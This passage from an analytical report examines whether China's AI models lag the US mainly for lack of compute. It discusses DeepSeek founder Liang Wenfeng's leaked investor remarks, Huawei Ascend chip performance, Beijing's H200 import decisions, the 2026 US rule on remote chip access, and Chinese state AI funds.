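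In November 2025 Ren went further and predicted an oversupply of computing power, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shortage of compute holds China back. Huawei needs buyers to think its chips are adequate and the state to think they still require help, and Ren's description of them as "a generation behind" but practical serves both purposes.

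Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, has stated the cut-off argument most clearly, applying it to software. Programmers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a platform with many years of tools and code behind it, and some Chinese chipmakers design their products to be compatible with it. In TMTPost's *Huawei's Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei's Rotating Chair*, Xu explained that Huawei refuses to do this because a company that invests heavily in compatibility is stuck if CUDA one day becomes unavailable. Huawei built its own equivalents, CANN and MindSpore, over the objections of many experts. Sun (2025) reported in September that Xu also admitted Huawei's tools still lagged behind Nvidia's and blamed habit for engineers' reluctance to switch. Engineers also have practical reasons not to switch. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes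 the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs.

### Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks

The fullest version of the argument from a developer comes from a private online meeting in May 2026, where Liang Wenfeng, the founder and chief executive of DeepSeek, answered investors' questions for about four hours. Minutes leaked in July, and a purported transcript soon followed. Liang has confirmed neither, but he paused a new funding round, reportedly in anger at the leak, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. His reaction suggests that the meeting took place and that at least some of the text is genuine, but it isn't evidence that any particular figure is accurate.

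Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, citing the minutes, that Liang told the investors China's biggest shortfall was in resources, and that every difference in talent, models and applications stemmed from computing power. He estimated that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies. He said it had achieved comparable results with about one-twentieth of their compute and aimed to cut the lag to between three and six months. Another account of the meeting, Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*, puts the lag at about two years.

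Both estimates are longer than any published for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Liang may have been thinking of American models that the public hasn't seen. He was also raising money, and a large gap that chips can close is a good reason to invest in a company that wants to buy chips. A national AI fund invested in the round, so his audience included the state.

Liang's best evidence that compute matters was about the size of models. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text they process. These are called the active parameters. A standard approximation for the number of operations needed to train a model is

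C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). With the same text, ten times as many active parameters take ten times as much compute. Liang put the largest models at about 800 billion active parameters and the most advanced Chinese ones at tens of billions. DeepSeek could not train a model of the larger size, he said, even if it spent all the new money on compute.

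Huawei was part of his solution. Liang considered its newest system, the 950 SuperPod, comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems if it used about four Huawei chips for each Nvidia chip. The main limit was Huawei's production capacity. He expected most of the software problems to be solved within a year and CUDA's advantage to erode. To depend less on CUDA, DeepSeek was already writing code in its own language, Tile Language, which reduced performance by 1 or 2 percent. The accounts differ again on price. In Zhang's account, the Huawei and Nvidia systems cost about the same, while in Digital Citizen's, Liang was willing to pay a premium of 50 to 200 percent.

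According to ChinaTalk, however, Liang said that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a domestic hardware ecosystem. He said the big internet companies needed the chips more, since DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the quotation is accurate, one of Huawei's most prominent customers sees the purchase partly as a contribution to the national project. The investors seem to have had doubts too, since they asked more questions about training on Chinese chips than about anything else.

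### How much of the lag is compute?

Liang's answers later in the same meeting don't fit his claim that everything comes down to compute. The Low Down (2026), a newsletter from Momentum Works, translated part of the purported transcript. In it, an investor asked about post-training, the stage after a model's initial training when developers teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Liang replied that the gap was mainly in high-quality data annotation, in which people write or grade the examples a model learns from. He said American companies had started earlier, while Chinese companies had worked on it seriously for only about half a year, and that there was a limit to how fast they could expand that didn't depend on money or chips. He thought the problem would be largely solved in China within a year.

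Liang was not consistent about this. A few questions earlier, he had said that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much annotation as the Americans, because skilled annotation costs as much in China as in the United States. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data themselves. So money matters as well as time, but neither explanation involves a shortage of chips. More Ascend chips would not have produced the missing annotations by the summer.

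Liang was less worried about talent. He compared the shortage of AI specialists to the early days of websites, when companies couldn't find enough people to build them, and expected training to fix it in two or three years. He was more critical of how China uses its resources. He said they are spread thin because China has far too many companies building large foundation models, while the United States has perhaps three. Some of the compute shortage at each Chinese laboratory therefore results from competition inside China, and mergers would relieve it faster than new chip factories.

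Research culture is harder to weigh. Liang considered continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its training, the most important unsolved problem, and said that exploring it took ideas and very few chips. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek leaves about half of its employees' working time for research of their own choosing, in contrast to the rush to be first across much of China's internet industry. In the DigiChina forum on the plan, Murphy points to the older problem that companies often fail to pick up breakthroughs from state universities and institutes, which produce a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States. Ren's plea for basic research and Xi's decision to name theory before chips also fit the view that China lacks more than hardware, as does an article in the industry newspaper China Electronics News (2026), which lists insufficient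 computing power as one obstacle among several.

A good reply to these objections is that data and talent are partly consequences of compute, as Liang claimed. A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments, so its researchers learn faster and good researchers want to work there. It can also use models to generate and grade practice material, which replaces some human annotation. American companies began annotating early partly because they had the money and the chips to make use of the results.

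Kimi K3, which came out after the meeting, is a useful test. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, puts its active parameters at 104 billion, about an eighth of the number Liang gave for the largest models. Artificial Analysis nevertheless ranked it third in the world at its release. A large shortfall in compute had led to a lag of months. Good design evidently makes up for a lot of that shortfall, and distillation may too. Nobody has published a breakdown of the lag by cause. Compute is probably the largest single cause among the top models, where size still helps, but according to Liang, Chinese laboratories would have stayed behind for a while even with unlimited chips.

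### Training and serving on Ascend chips

Suppose compute is the main cause. It still matters whether Chinese chips can supply it, and the answer depends on the task. Serving a model means running it to answer users, a job that often depends on how fast a chip can move data through its memory. Training requires far more arithmetic, and thousands of chips must exchange results constantly, so that one slow or broken machine can hold up the rest. Cunningham estimates how many Ascend chips it takes to match one of Nvidia's GB300s:

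| Measure | Ascend chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and speed | about 2 |
| Raw computing power, and serving | about 3 to 5 |
| Training a frontier model | about 8 to 10 |

Liang's four-to-one ratio is therefore reasonable for serving models but much too optimistic for training them. For serving, the newest Ascend chip even uses about as much energy per token as the GB300.

DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips fits this pattern. The company adapted V4 to them, and Reuters reported that they were used for some of its training. But "training" can refer to several stages, and there is no good evidence that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for pre-training, the long and expensive first stage. Cunningham calculates that the 16,000 Ascend chips allocated to DeepSeek could serve its users and handle much of its post-training. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their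 most important training runs.

The best evidence for training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a company better known for food delivery, which reported training a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which only about 48 billion are active, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The formula above gives about 10^25 operations. Meituan also disclosed that each chip had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out Huawei's newer models, so the chips were probably the old 910B or something similar. On that assumption, Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 33 days. Meituan hasn't published how long the run actually took or how much of that time the chips spent doing useful work.

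LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier. This doesn't mean that Ascend chips make worse models, because the same calculation should give nearly the same model on any hardware that completes it. Training on weaker chips instead takes more time, electricity and engineering effort.

For a model the size of Kimi K3, Cunningham estimates that the final training run would take about 49 days on 50,000 of the newest Ascend chips, with a range of 33 to 146 days, and about five days on the same number of GB300s. The final run may use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model. If it used a fifth, and the rest of the work slowed down in proportion, development would take about 245 days of the cluster's time instead of 25, a difference of about seven months. This is pessimistic because some of the other work resembles serving, which Huawei's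 chips handle better than training, and a laboratory could use more chips. Still, the public lag at the end of 2026 is only about three months, and a rule that made Chinese laboratories replace their Nvidia chips with Ascends could easily double it.

A laboratory benefits from adding Chinese chips to whatever foreign ones it can get, because any extra compute helps. Most Chinese executives who praise Ascend chips are describing cases where the alternative to a Huawei chip is no chip at all. Their praise is a good reason to make Chinese chips, but it does little to justify banning foreign ones.

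The long-run case for requiring Chinese chips is that software improves when many engineers use it and report what breaks, and they have little reason to struggle with Huawei's tools while Nvidia's are available. Xu compared this to dating, because a company has to try Ascend to find out whether the two are compatible. Planners call the same idea "use to promote breakthroughs" (以用促攻). A few months of extra lag now might be worth accepting for a working alternative to CUDA later, especially if Washington tightens its controls again. But people who cite the gap as a reason to require Chinese chips seldom mention that the requirement would widen it first.

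Supply limits how fast any of this can happen. Liang estimated that training a model of the largest size would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. Cunningham's ratio for training would put the Ascend figure at 400,000 to 500,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of the 950DT, the version with the faster memory, in all of 2026. Other Chinese companies' AI chips use different software and networking, so developers can't easily combine them with Huawei's in one large training cluster.

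Moving production to China has also made individual chips weaker in some respects. Many of the main processor dies in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Huawei made each die about 40 percent smaller, probably because SMIC's less mature process produces too many defects in large dies.

The worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 will depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. Those chips aren't "independent and controllable", even though they carry a Chinese brand. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

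## The argument for buying American chips

Huawei's limited output is also the best reason to keep buying from Nvidia. A Chinese executive can accept the first two steps of the argument for Chinese chips, that Chinese models trail and that they trail mainly for lack of compute, and still favor American chips because Nvidia can deliver good ones now, while Chinese factories will need years to deliver enough. Graylin and colleagues mention projections from the US Congress that China will be able to make an equivalent of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, in 2028. That wait is long compared with the roughly three months by which Chinese laboratories trail.

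Chinese executives rarely argue openly for buying American chips, probably because Xi has called for domestic ones. They do say in public that they are short of compute, but outsiders have to guess what they want done about it, as happened after a conference in Beijing in January 2026.

### The AGI-Next summit

Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer also known as Z.ai, held the AGI-Next summit on 10 January 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates the speeches and the closing panel into English, cut to about half the length of the Chinese transcript. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) translates only the panel.

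Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and a Tsinghua professor, warned against reading too much into China's open-source successes. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that "our gap might still be widening" because most American models are closed. Geopolitechs quotes him as saying that the gap "may not have narrowed", which is a milder claim.

Tang gave no figure, and his reason is weaker than it sounds, because anyone can test a model with secret parameters if the company sells access to it. Closed models hide the size of the gap only if American companies are also holding back better ones. Particle News' *Chinese AI leaders see less than 20% chance of overtaking US* explained the remark this way. Public estimates have since pointed the other way, although they leave out any unreleased models.

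Lin Junyang, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, thought the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. That is higher than the estimated seven-to-one ratio between the two countries' total compute, but it fits the ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's production. Lin may also have been comparing companies rather than countries.

More usefully, he said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, while his own side used most of its compute to serve customers. If so, the gap in research compute is wider than the gap in total compute. Suppose an American company has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese company uses a fifth. The American company then has 25 times as much compute for research (10 × 0.5 / 0.2).

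The same arithmetic makes imported chips attractive. If customer demand stays the same, the Chinese company can double its research compute by adding only 20 percent to its stock of chips. But demand rarely stays the same, and a company with more demand than it can meet may use the new chips for customers rather than research.

Li Guangmi, who moderated the panel, ended by asking how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called this a dangerous question. Pressed for a number, he said 20 percent and added that this was already very optimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported the figure as "less than 20 percent". Neither version can serve as an estimate of the gap, because Lin was forecasting whether a Chinese company would take the lead.

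Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent, thought the probability was "quite high", because Chinese teams quickly copy whatever someone has proved possible and often improve on it. He said the main bottlenecks in compute were chip production, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and the software around the chips. But he considered attitudes more important. He said Chinese researchers preferred safe problems and too few would bet on an untried approach.

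Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, spoke about efficiency, including a training method that let a model learn as much from half the text. Yang Qiang, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compared AI to the internet, where China started late and went on to produce WeChat.

### Were the speakers lobbying?

The next day, Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cited an unnamed China tech analyst who suggested that the speakers were trying to persuade Beijing to let companies buy the H200.

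The timing of the summit is consistent with an argument for buying American chips. Five days later, Washington published a new licensing policy for chips such as the H200, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sales then depended largely on Beijing, which Particle News reported had asked some companies to pause their H200 orders. Lin worked for Alibaba and Yao for Tencent, both obvious buyers. Li Guangmi closed the panel by appealing for more compute for young researchers.

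But most of the speakers asked for other things when they discussed how China could take the lead:

| Speaker | What would help |
|---|---|
| Tang Jie | Less routine delivery work for researchers, a better business environment |
| Lin Junyang | Designing models and chips together, more appetite for risk |
| Yao Shunyu | Chinese lithography, chip software, business customers who pay, bolder research |
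| Yang Qiang | Companies that adapt general models to each business customer |
| Li Guangmi | More money and compute for young researchers |

None of the speakers asked for foreign chips. Yao's lithography machines would help China do without them. Lin regretted a missed chance to help Alibaba's own chip designers, who had asked him in 2021 what AI models would look like in three years. In Geopolitechs' translation, Tang called brute-force scaling the dumbest way to make models more intelligent, which someone who wanted the government to let in more chips would be unlikely to say. Nobody in that translation mentions Nvidia or export controls. Semafor and The Decoder both report that speakers cited the controls as an obstacle, but they may have done so elsewhere at the summit. The speakers' silence about Nvidia doesn't prove much, because asking for American chips by name at a public event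 in Beijing would have been awkward.

The remarks also have simpler explanations. The summit was mainly about technology. Both Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) and The Standard's *AI trend shifts from simple chat to intelligent agents* led with the move from chatbots to agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The panel discussed China's chances because Li Guangmi asked about them, as the last of four topics. Lin's complaint about customers using up the compute is one a head of research might make to his own employer. Tang's company had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, so he had a commercial reason to sound more confident than he did.

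The evidence for the lobbying theory is therefore one anonymous analyst's account and some suggestive timing. The theory is plausible for Lin and Li Guangmi, who described a shortage that H200s could relieve, but unlikely for Tang and Yao.

### Beijing's decisions on the H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, reducing its computing power to meet American export limits. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, hidden features that could let outsiders track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. China rejected imports of the H20 that year, according to Invezz's *China's AI stock rally gets a Jensen Huang boost* (2026). Chinese laboratories lost little training capacity as a result, because the H20 has much less raw computing power than Huawei's 910C,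 though it is good at running trained models.

The H200 was harder to refuse because it has about the same computing power as an H100, with more memory, while Huawei's newest Ascend has only about half the computing power. Washington began approving licences in December 2025. The January rule capped each chip's shipments to China at half of its shipments to customers in the United States, according to the Federal Register. By the end of May, American officials had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records, which a House committee released in November, list the chips as "Approved, not shipped".

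Beijing seems to have been the main obstacle in those months. Nvidia restarted production of the H200 in March after Chinese customers placed orders, and Tencent signalled that it would buy. But on 29 April, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China's AI must take "the path of independent innovation" to withstand containment. Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) gives this as part of the reason the chips had not arrived.

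President Trump gave a similar explanation after visiting Beijing in May. He said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and because it wanted to develop its own chips. According to an account from Fudan University, he first said the subject hadn't come up and then said it had, which makes his explanation less reliable. Counterpoint Research thought the visit had reopened a controlled channel for buying the H200, and named Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among about ten companies involved.

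In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could now buy a limited number of H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Demand for AI was high, but the government also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and had cybersecurity concerns. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) cites analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while remaining focused on self-sufficiency. If they were right, officials had accepted the argument for buying American chips, but only for the short term.

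Even a limited quota could have made a large difference. Huawei is expected to make about 320,000 Ascend 950DT chips in 2026, with roughly the computing power of 160,000 H200s. A quota of 200,000 H200s would have exceeded that and equalled about two and a half data centres the size of Horinger.

If production capacity is Huawei's main limit, as Liang told DeepSeek's investors, the company can sell every chip it makes even if Nvidia also sells in China. In that case, the common objection that every Nvidia chip sold there is a lost sale for Huawei is wrong. A better objection is that imports would slow the improvement of Huawei's software. An import quota is a reasonable compromise, because laboratories can use Nvidia's H200s for their most important training runs and will still need Huawei's Ascends for much of their other work.

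In practice, few chips arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, under import licences that China granted case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China. In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China despite Washington's approval, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

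### Renting chips abroad

Chinese laboratories can also rent time on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. Chips rented this way were decisive in developing Kimi K3, according to reporting cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). In early November 2026, Moonshot was looking for more in Europe through what Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, calls a loophole in American law. Supply was already tightening. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers, and that a rack of B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market.

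On 19 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close the loophole with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. The bureau will decide applications case by case. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future chip supplies. The bureau exempted recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, so Alibaba and ByteDance may be able to keep some of their rented compute.

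The bureau also added a general licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

The threshold for "large amounts" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of computing power. KIberblick converts that to about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. Cunningham estimates that the final training run for a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 250,000 chip-days on GB300s. If a B200 is about as fast as a GB300, the same run on 330 B200s would take about two years.

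If a laboratory rented slightly less than the limit in many places, the bureau would count any linked data centres together, and small, unconnected batches of chips would be useful mainly for serving customers and running minor experiments.

Moonshot responded within days by scrapping a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas compute. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One of the sources said American companies' defences against distillation had already helped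 delay it, and that the new rule could push it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot's twelve months is the time between one of its models and the next, not a forecast of China's lag behind the United States. But a longer interval between models increases the average lag. Suppose a model is two months behind on the day of its release and American models keep improving steadily. If its successor arrives six months later, the lag will have grown to eight months by then, with an average of five. If the successor takes a year, the lag will reach 14 months, with an average of eight. Doubling the interval from six months to a year therefore adds three months to the average lag, even if each new model starts out as close to the American models as the last one did.

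That calculation is for a single company, while China's lag depends on whichever Chinese company has the best model at the time. A strong release from DeepSeek or Alibaba would therefore shorten it. Smaller updates can also shorten it, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only three months after K3. But the rule also affects Moonshot's Chinese rivals, and new models may start further behind if their developers have less compute. In November, Ahmed reported a figure of up to nine months for the lag itself.

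Both sides in China can cite the November rule. If losing rented chips would double the time between Moonshot's releases, American chips matter a great deal and more of them would help. But Washington has also just shown that it can take them away. A rental can end within months, whereas an H200 in a Chinese data centre will keep working after sales stop, even if its owner can't replace it. A government that fears a cut-off therefore has reason to import as many chips as it can beforehand and keep them at home. In August, however, most of the H200s licensed for ByteDance and Tencent had to stay abroad, where Washington can more easily cut off access to them.

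## The argument for state money

People who want the Chinese state to fund AI usually start from a shortfall in models, compute or investment, and then assume that private investors won't make it up. That assumption matters more than the size of the shortfall. If private money is available, even a large shortfall is no reason for the state to add more. And if the shortfall comes from something that money can't buy quickly, public funds won't reduce it.

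### A warning to the premier

On 13 March 2024 Premier Li Qiang visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research organisation. State television showed some slides from a presentation there, and the South China Morning Post reported their contents. According to the slides, Chinese developers had built most of their large language models on Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta, and China had "a serious lack of self-sufficiency". Chinese firms also made dozens of AI chips with different designs and software, so training a model of 100 billion parameters on them was "very unstable". Another problem was getting models to produce factual content while taking ideology into account.

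Other reports, including Nover's *China worries about falling behind on AI* and Mendoza (2024), described this as a warning from the academy's own researchers. The broadcast didn't name an author, but the slides carried the logo of Zhipu, Tang Jie's company. Zhipu confirmed it was present and said it had already built a model with 100 billion parameters. The warning about foreign models may still have been right, but it probably came from a company that was advising Li while it had a Chinese model to sell.

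None of these reports mentions a request for money, and Li didn't promise any. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier stresses deep integration of sci-tech, industrial innovation* (2024), he called for breakthroughs in computing power, data and algorithms, and encouraged the chip equipment maker Naura to invest more in research. The readout doesn't mention a gap with the United States, though CGTN (2024), the state broadcaster's foreign-language channel, reports that he told the academy to aim for the world's advanced level. His main offer was lighter regulation. Chen, in *As China plays catch-up in AI advancements, Premier Li vows more leeway*, quotes him promising room for trial and error so that China could "overtake rivals at the bend".

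The state set up a third national chip fund within eleven weeks of the slides and a national AI fund within ten months. The slides may not have prompted them, however. The earlier chip funds dated from 2014 and 2019, so another in 2024 fits a five-year pattern, and eleven weeks is very little time to assemble a fund with 19 shareholders.

China's reliance on Llama ended mostly without state money. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. DeepSeek, whose R1 model helped greatly in that shift, took no outside investment until 2026.

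### What the policy papers ask for

Three economists, Qian, Yang and Shi, make the fullest case for state spending in *Reshaping the policy system of AI big model industry* (2025), which compares American and Chinese policy. They find China behind in almost everything they count. By their figures, investors put $605 billion into American AI companies and $86 billion into Chinese ones between 2014 and 2024. Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of the text on the world's leading websites, while English makes up 59.3 percent, and Chinese internet platforms don't share their data with one another. China has fewer than four qualified candidates for every ten job openings in AI chips and machine learning.

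They recommend more public research money, especially for basic theory, along with tax breaks, subsidies and state investment in data centres, cloud platforms and fast networks, but they don't say how much. They also want open data, as well as visas and career paths that would attract foreign specialists. Neither measure needs to cost much.

The investment figures come from an American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. The American total covers nearly 60,000 investments and the Chinese total 8,194, so the average was about $10 million per investment in both countries. China's total was lower because it had far fewer deals and about a fifth as many companies. This is a better argument for making it easier to start and fund a company than for giving large sums to the existing leaders.

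Qian and colleagues argue that private money wouldn't be enough. They estimate that building large models costs more than $800 million up front, which they think American technology giants can afford and Chinese companies realistically can't. That was a reasonable worry when they submitted the article in September 2024, but less than two years later DeepSeek raised about nine times that amount in a single funding round. They also concede that, according to much of the research on industrial policy, governments are likely to do badly at backing new technologies. In their own account of American success, companies lead and the state follows.

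Xu Tianyi's *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议* (October 2025), published by the Bank of China's research institute, gives similar advice but describes a much smaller gap. Xu cites Stanford's finding that the performance gap on standard tests fell from 17.5 percent in 2023 to 0.3 percent in 2024, and considers the remaining difference slight. In Xu's view, China is weak in advanced chips and in earning money from AI. The study's recommendations for the state include faster development of Chinese AI chips and very large computing centres around Beijing, Shanghai, the Pearl River Delta and Chengdu, again without amounts.

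If the models are nearly level, the gap between them can't be the reason for the spending. Xu Tianyi relies instead on the risk of depending on foreign chips, which repeats the argument for Chinese chips. Computing centres would do little for the separate problem of commercial weakness, since the study attributes it largely to American customers' greater willingness to pay and to higher American wages, which let AI save employers more money. Xu Tianyi also exaggerates the difference in price. The study compares Alibaba's Qwen-Max, at 2.4 yuan per million tokens of input, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at $75, and calls the American price more than a hundred times higher. But GPT-4.5 was unusually expensive, at about 30 times the price of OpenAI's GPT-4o by the study's own figures. Using GPT-4o as the ordinary American price would make it roughly seven times the Chinese price.

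The Bank of China also has an interest in the subject, because it is a shareholder in the third chip fund.

Luo Zhiheng, chief economist at the brokerage Yuekai Securities, put the American lead at about seven months and said the United States had 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent, according to the AI-generated digest published with Caixin's *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026). He wants investment in chipmaking machines and chip-design software, and research funders who can wait a long time for results. He is also the only one of these writers who dwells on the risk of waste, warning that China could be left with redundant state-built infrastructure if practical uses of AI don't earn enough.

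### The funds and subsidies

The state has several ways of paying, and their sizes differ enormously.

| Instrument | Reported size | Reason officials give |
|---|---|---|
| Third chip fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan | None in the company registration |
| National AI fund, 2025 | 60.06 billion yuan | Building up the whole AI supply chain |
| State venture capital guidance fund | $138 billion | Growth of technology companies |
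| Compute subsidies | 1 to 10 million yuan per organisation a year | Cheap and easy access to compute |

The third chip fund is about as large as the first two together. *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) gives its size as $47.5 billion. The fund's shareholders include the finance ministry and the biggest state banks, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

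Much of the AI fund isn't new money. The chip fund and a Shanghai state asset manager set it up in January 2025, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*, so adding the two funds together counts some of the money twice. The AI fund is worth about $8.2 billion, less than 2 percent of the gap between the American and Chinese investment totals that Qian and colleagues cite. It invests in computing power, data, algorithms and applications, with an emphasis on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, according to Benzinga.

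The gap with the United States is not among the reasons in the table. This is weak evidence for the two national funds, because a company registration lists the kinds of business a fund may do and has no place for a justification. But when Huanqiu, the website of *Global Times*, announced the AI fund, it didn't mention an American lead either. It quoted an article by CAICT, the state institute, on what holds AI back in factories: doubts about reliability, a lack of good data, key software controlled by a few companies, and too few people who understand both AI and manufacturing. Journalists tend to be the ones who bring up international rivalry. Benzinga, for example, described the same fund as part of a Chinese ambition to dominate the global AI race.

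The AI fund's best-known investment, in DeepSeek, is small. The fund put 1 billion yuan into the company's 2026 round of just over 50 billion, according to an article translated by Sinocism (2026). Liang Wenfeng put in 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The state fund supplied about 2 percent of the money, which bought roughly a quarter of one percent of the company at the reported valuation. The investment may have been useful as a sign of official approval, but DeepSeek could have raised the money elsewhere.

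In the purported transcript of his meeting with investors, Liang said "the government won't give me a single cent", according to The Low Down. He was explaining why DeepSeek, unlike the old Bell Labs in the United States, must eventually make money. He seems to have meant that nobody was offering him a grant, whereas the fund, as a shareholder, expects a return on its investment.

Compute subsidies come closer to a grant. They cover 10 to 30 percent of a purchase on average, according to MERICS, and some are open to organisations that don't develop AI. With a 30 percent rate and a limit of 10 million yuan, an organisation reaches the limit after spending about 33 million yuan. Ten million yuan is about $1.5 million, or 1 percent of the deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia that Moonshot gave up in November 2026. The subsidies can matter to a university group or a young company, but they will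 hardly change how far China's best models lag.

The venture capital guidance fund is much larger, but it spreads its money over many technologies and managers. Nover reports in *China announces a state-backed AI fund* that Zheng Shanjie, who heads the state planning commission, announced the fund. By December 2025 its three regional funds had signed preliminary agreements with 49 smaller funds and 27 projects, and the eventual aim was 600 smaller funds, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025).

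Cities run similar schemes. In January 2026 Shanghai chose 17 funds, six of them in AI, to receive 4.71 billion yuan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The funds' combined size is 22.89 billion yuan, nearly five times what the city's own investment vehicles are contributing. Headline totals for Chinese state investment can therefore easily include money from other investors.

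Liang's complaint that too many Chinese companies are building large models applies to this spending. He expected three or four serious competitors to remain once the others found that the business wasn't very profitable. Hundreds of local funds and a subsidy for every organisation could delay that by supporting weak laboratories that would otherwise close. The low number of Chinese deals doesn't contradict him, because it covers AI companies of every kind. A country can have too few AI companies overall and still have too many laboratories training the same sort of model.

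The argument for state money doesn't show that the state should pick winners early. If officials had chosen national champions on the day of Li's visit to the academy, they could easily have passed over DeepSeek, which released R1 ten months later, and might well have chosen Zhipu, which was present that day.

### Computing centres

The largest proposal is for data centres. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the planning commission was drafting a five-year programme worth about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) for a national network of AI data centres. At least 80 percent of the technology, including the AI chips, would be Chinese, according to PCWPlus' *Kína brutális pénzt öntene az AI-adatközpontokba, de a chipek keresztbe tehetnek*, a Hungarian account of the Bloomberg report. State telecoms companies such as China Mobile would run most of the centres, and the commission wanted them linked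 by 2028. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) emphasised the loss to American chipmakers, while PCWPlus presented the programme as an attempt to catch up with the United States. Officials haven't published a draft, so their reasons are unknown.

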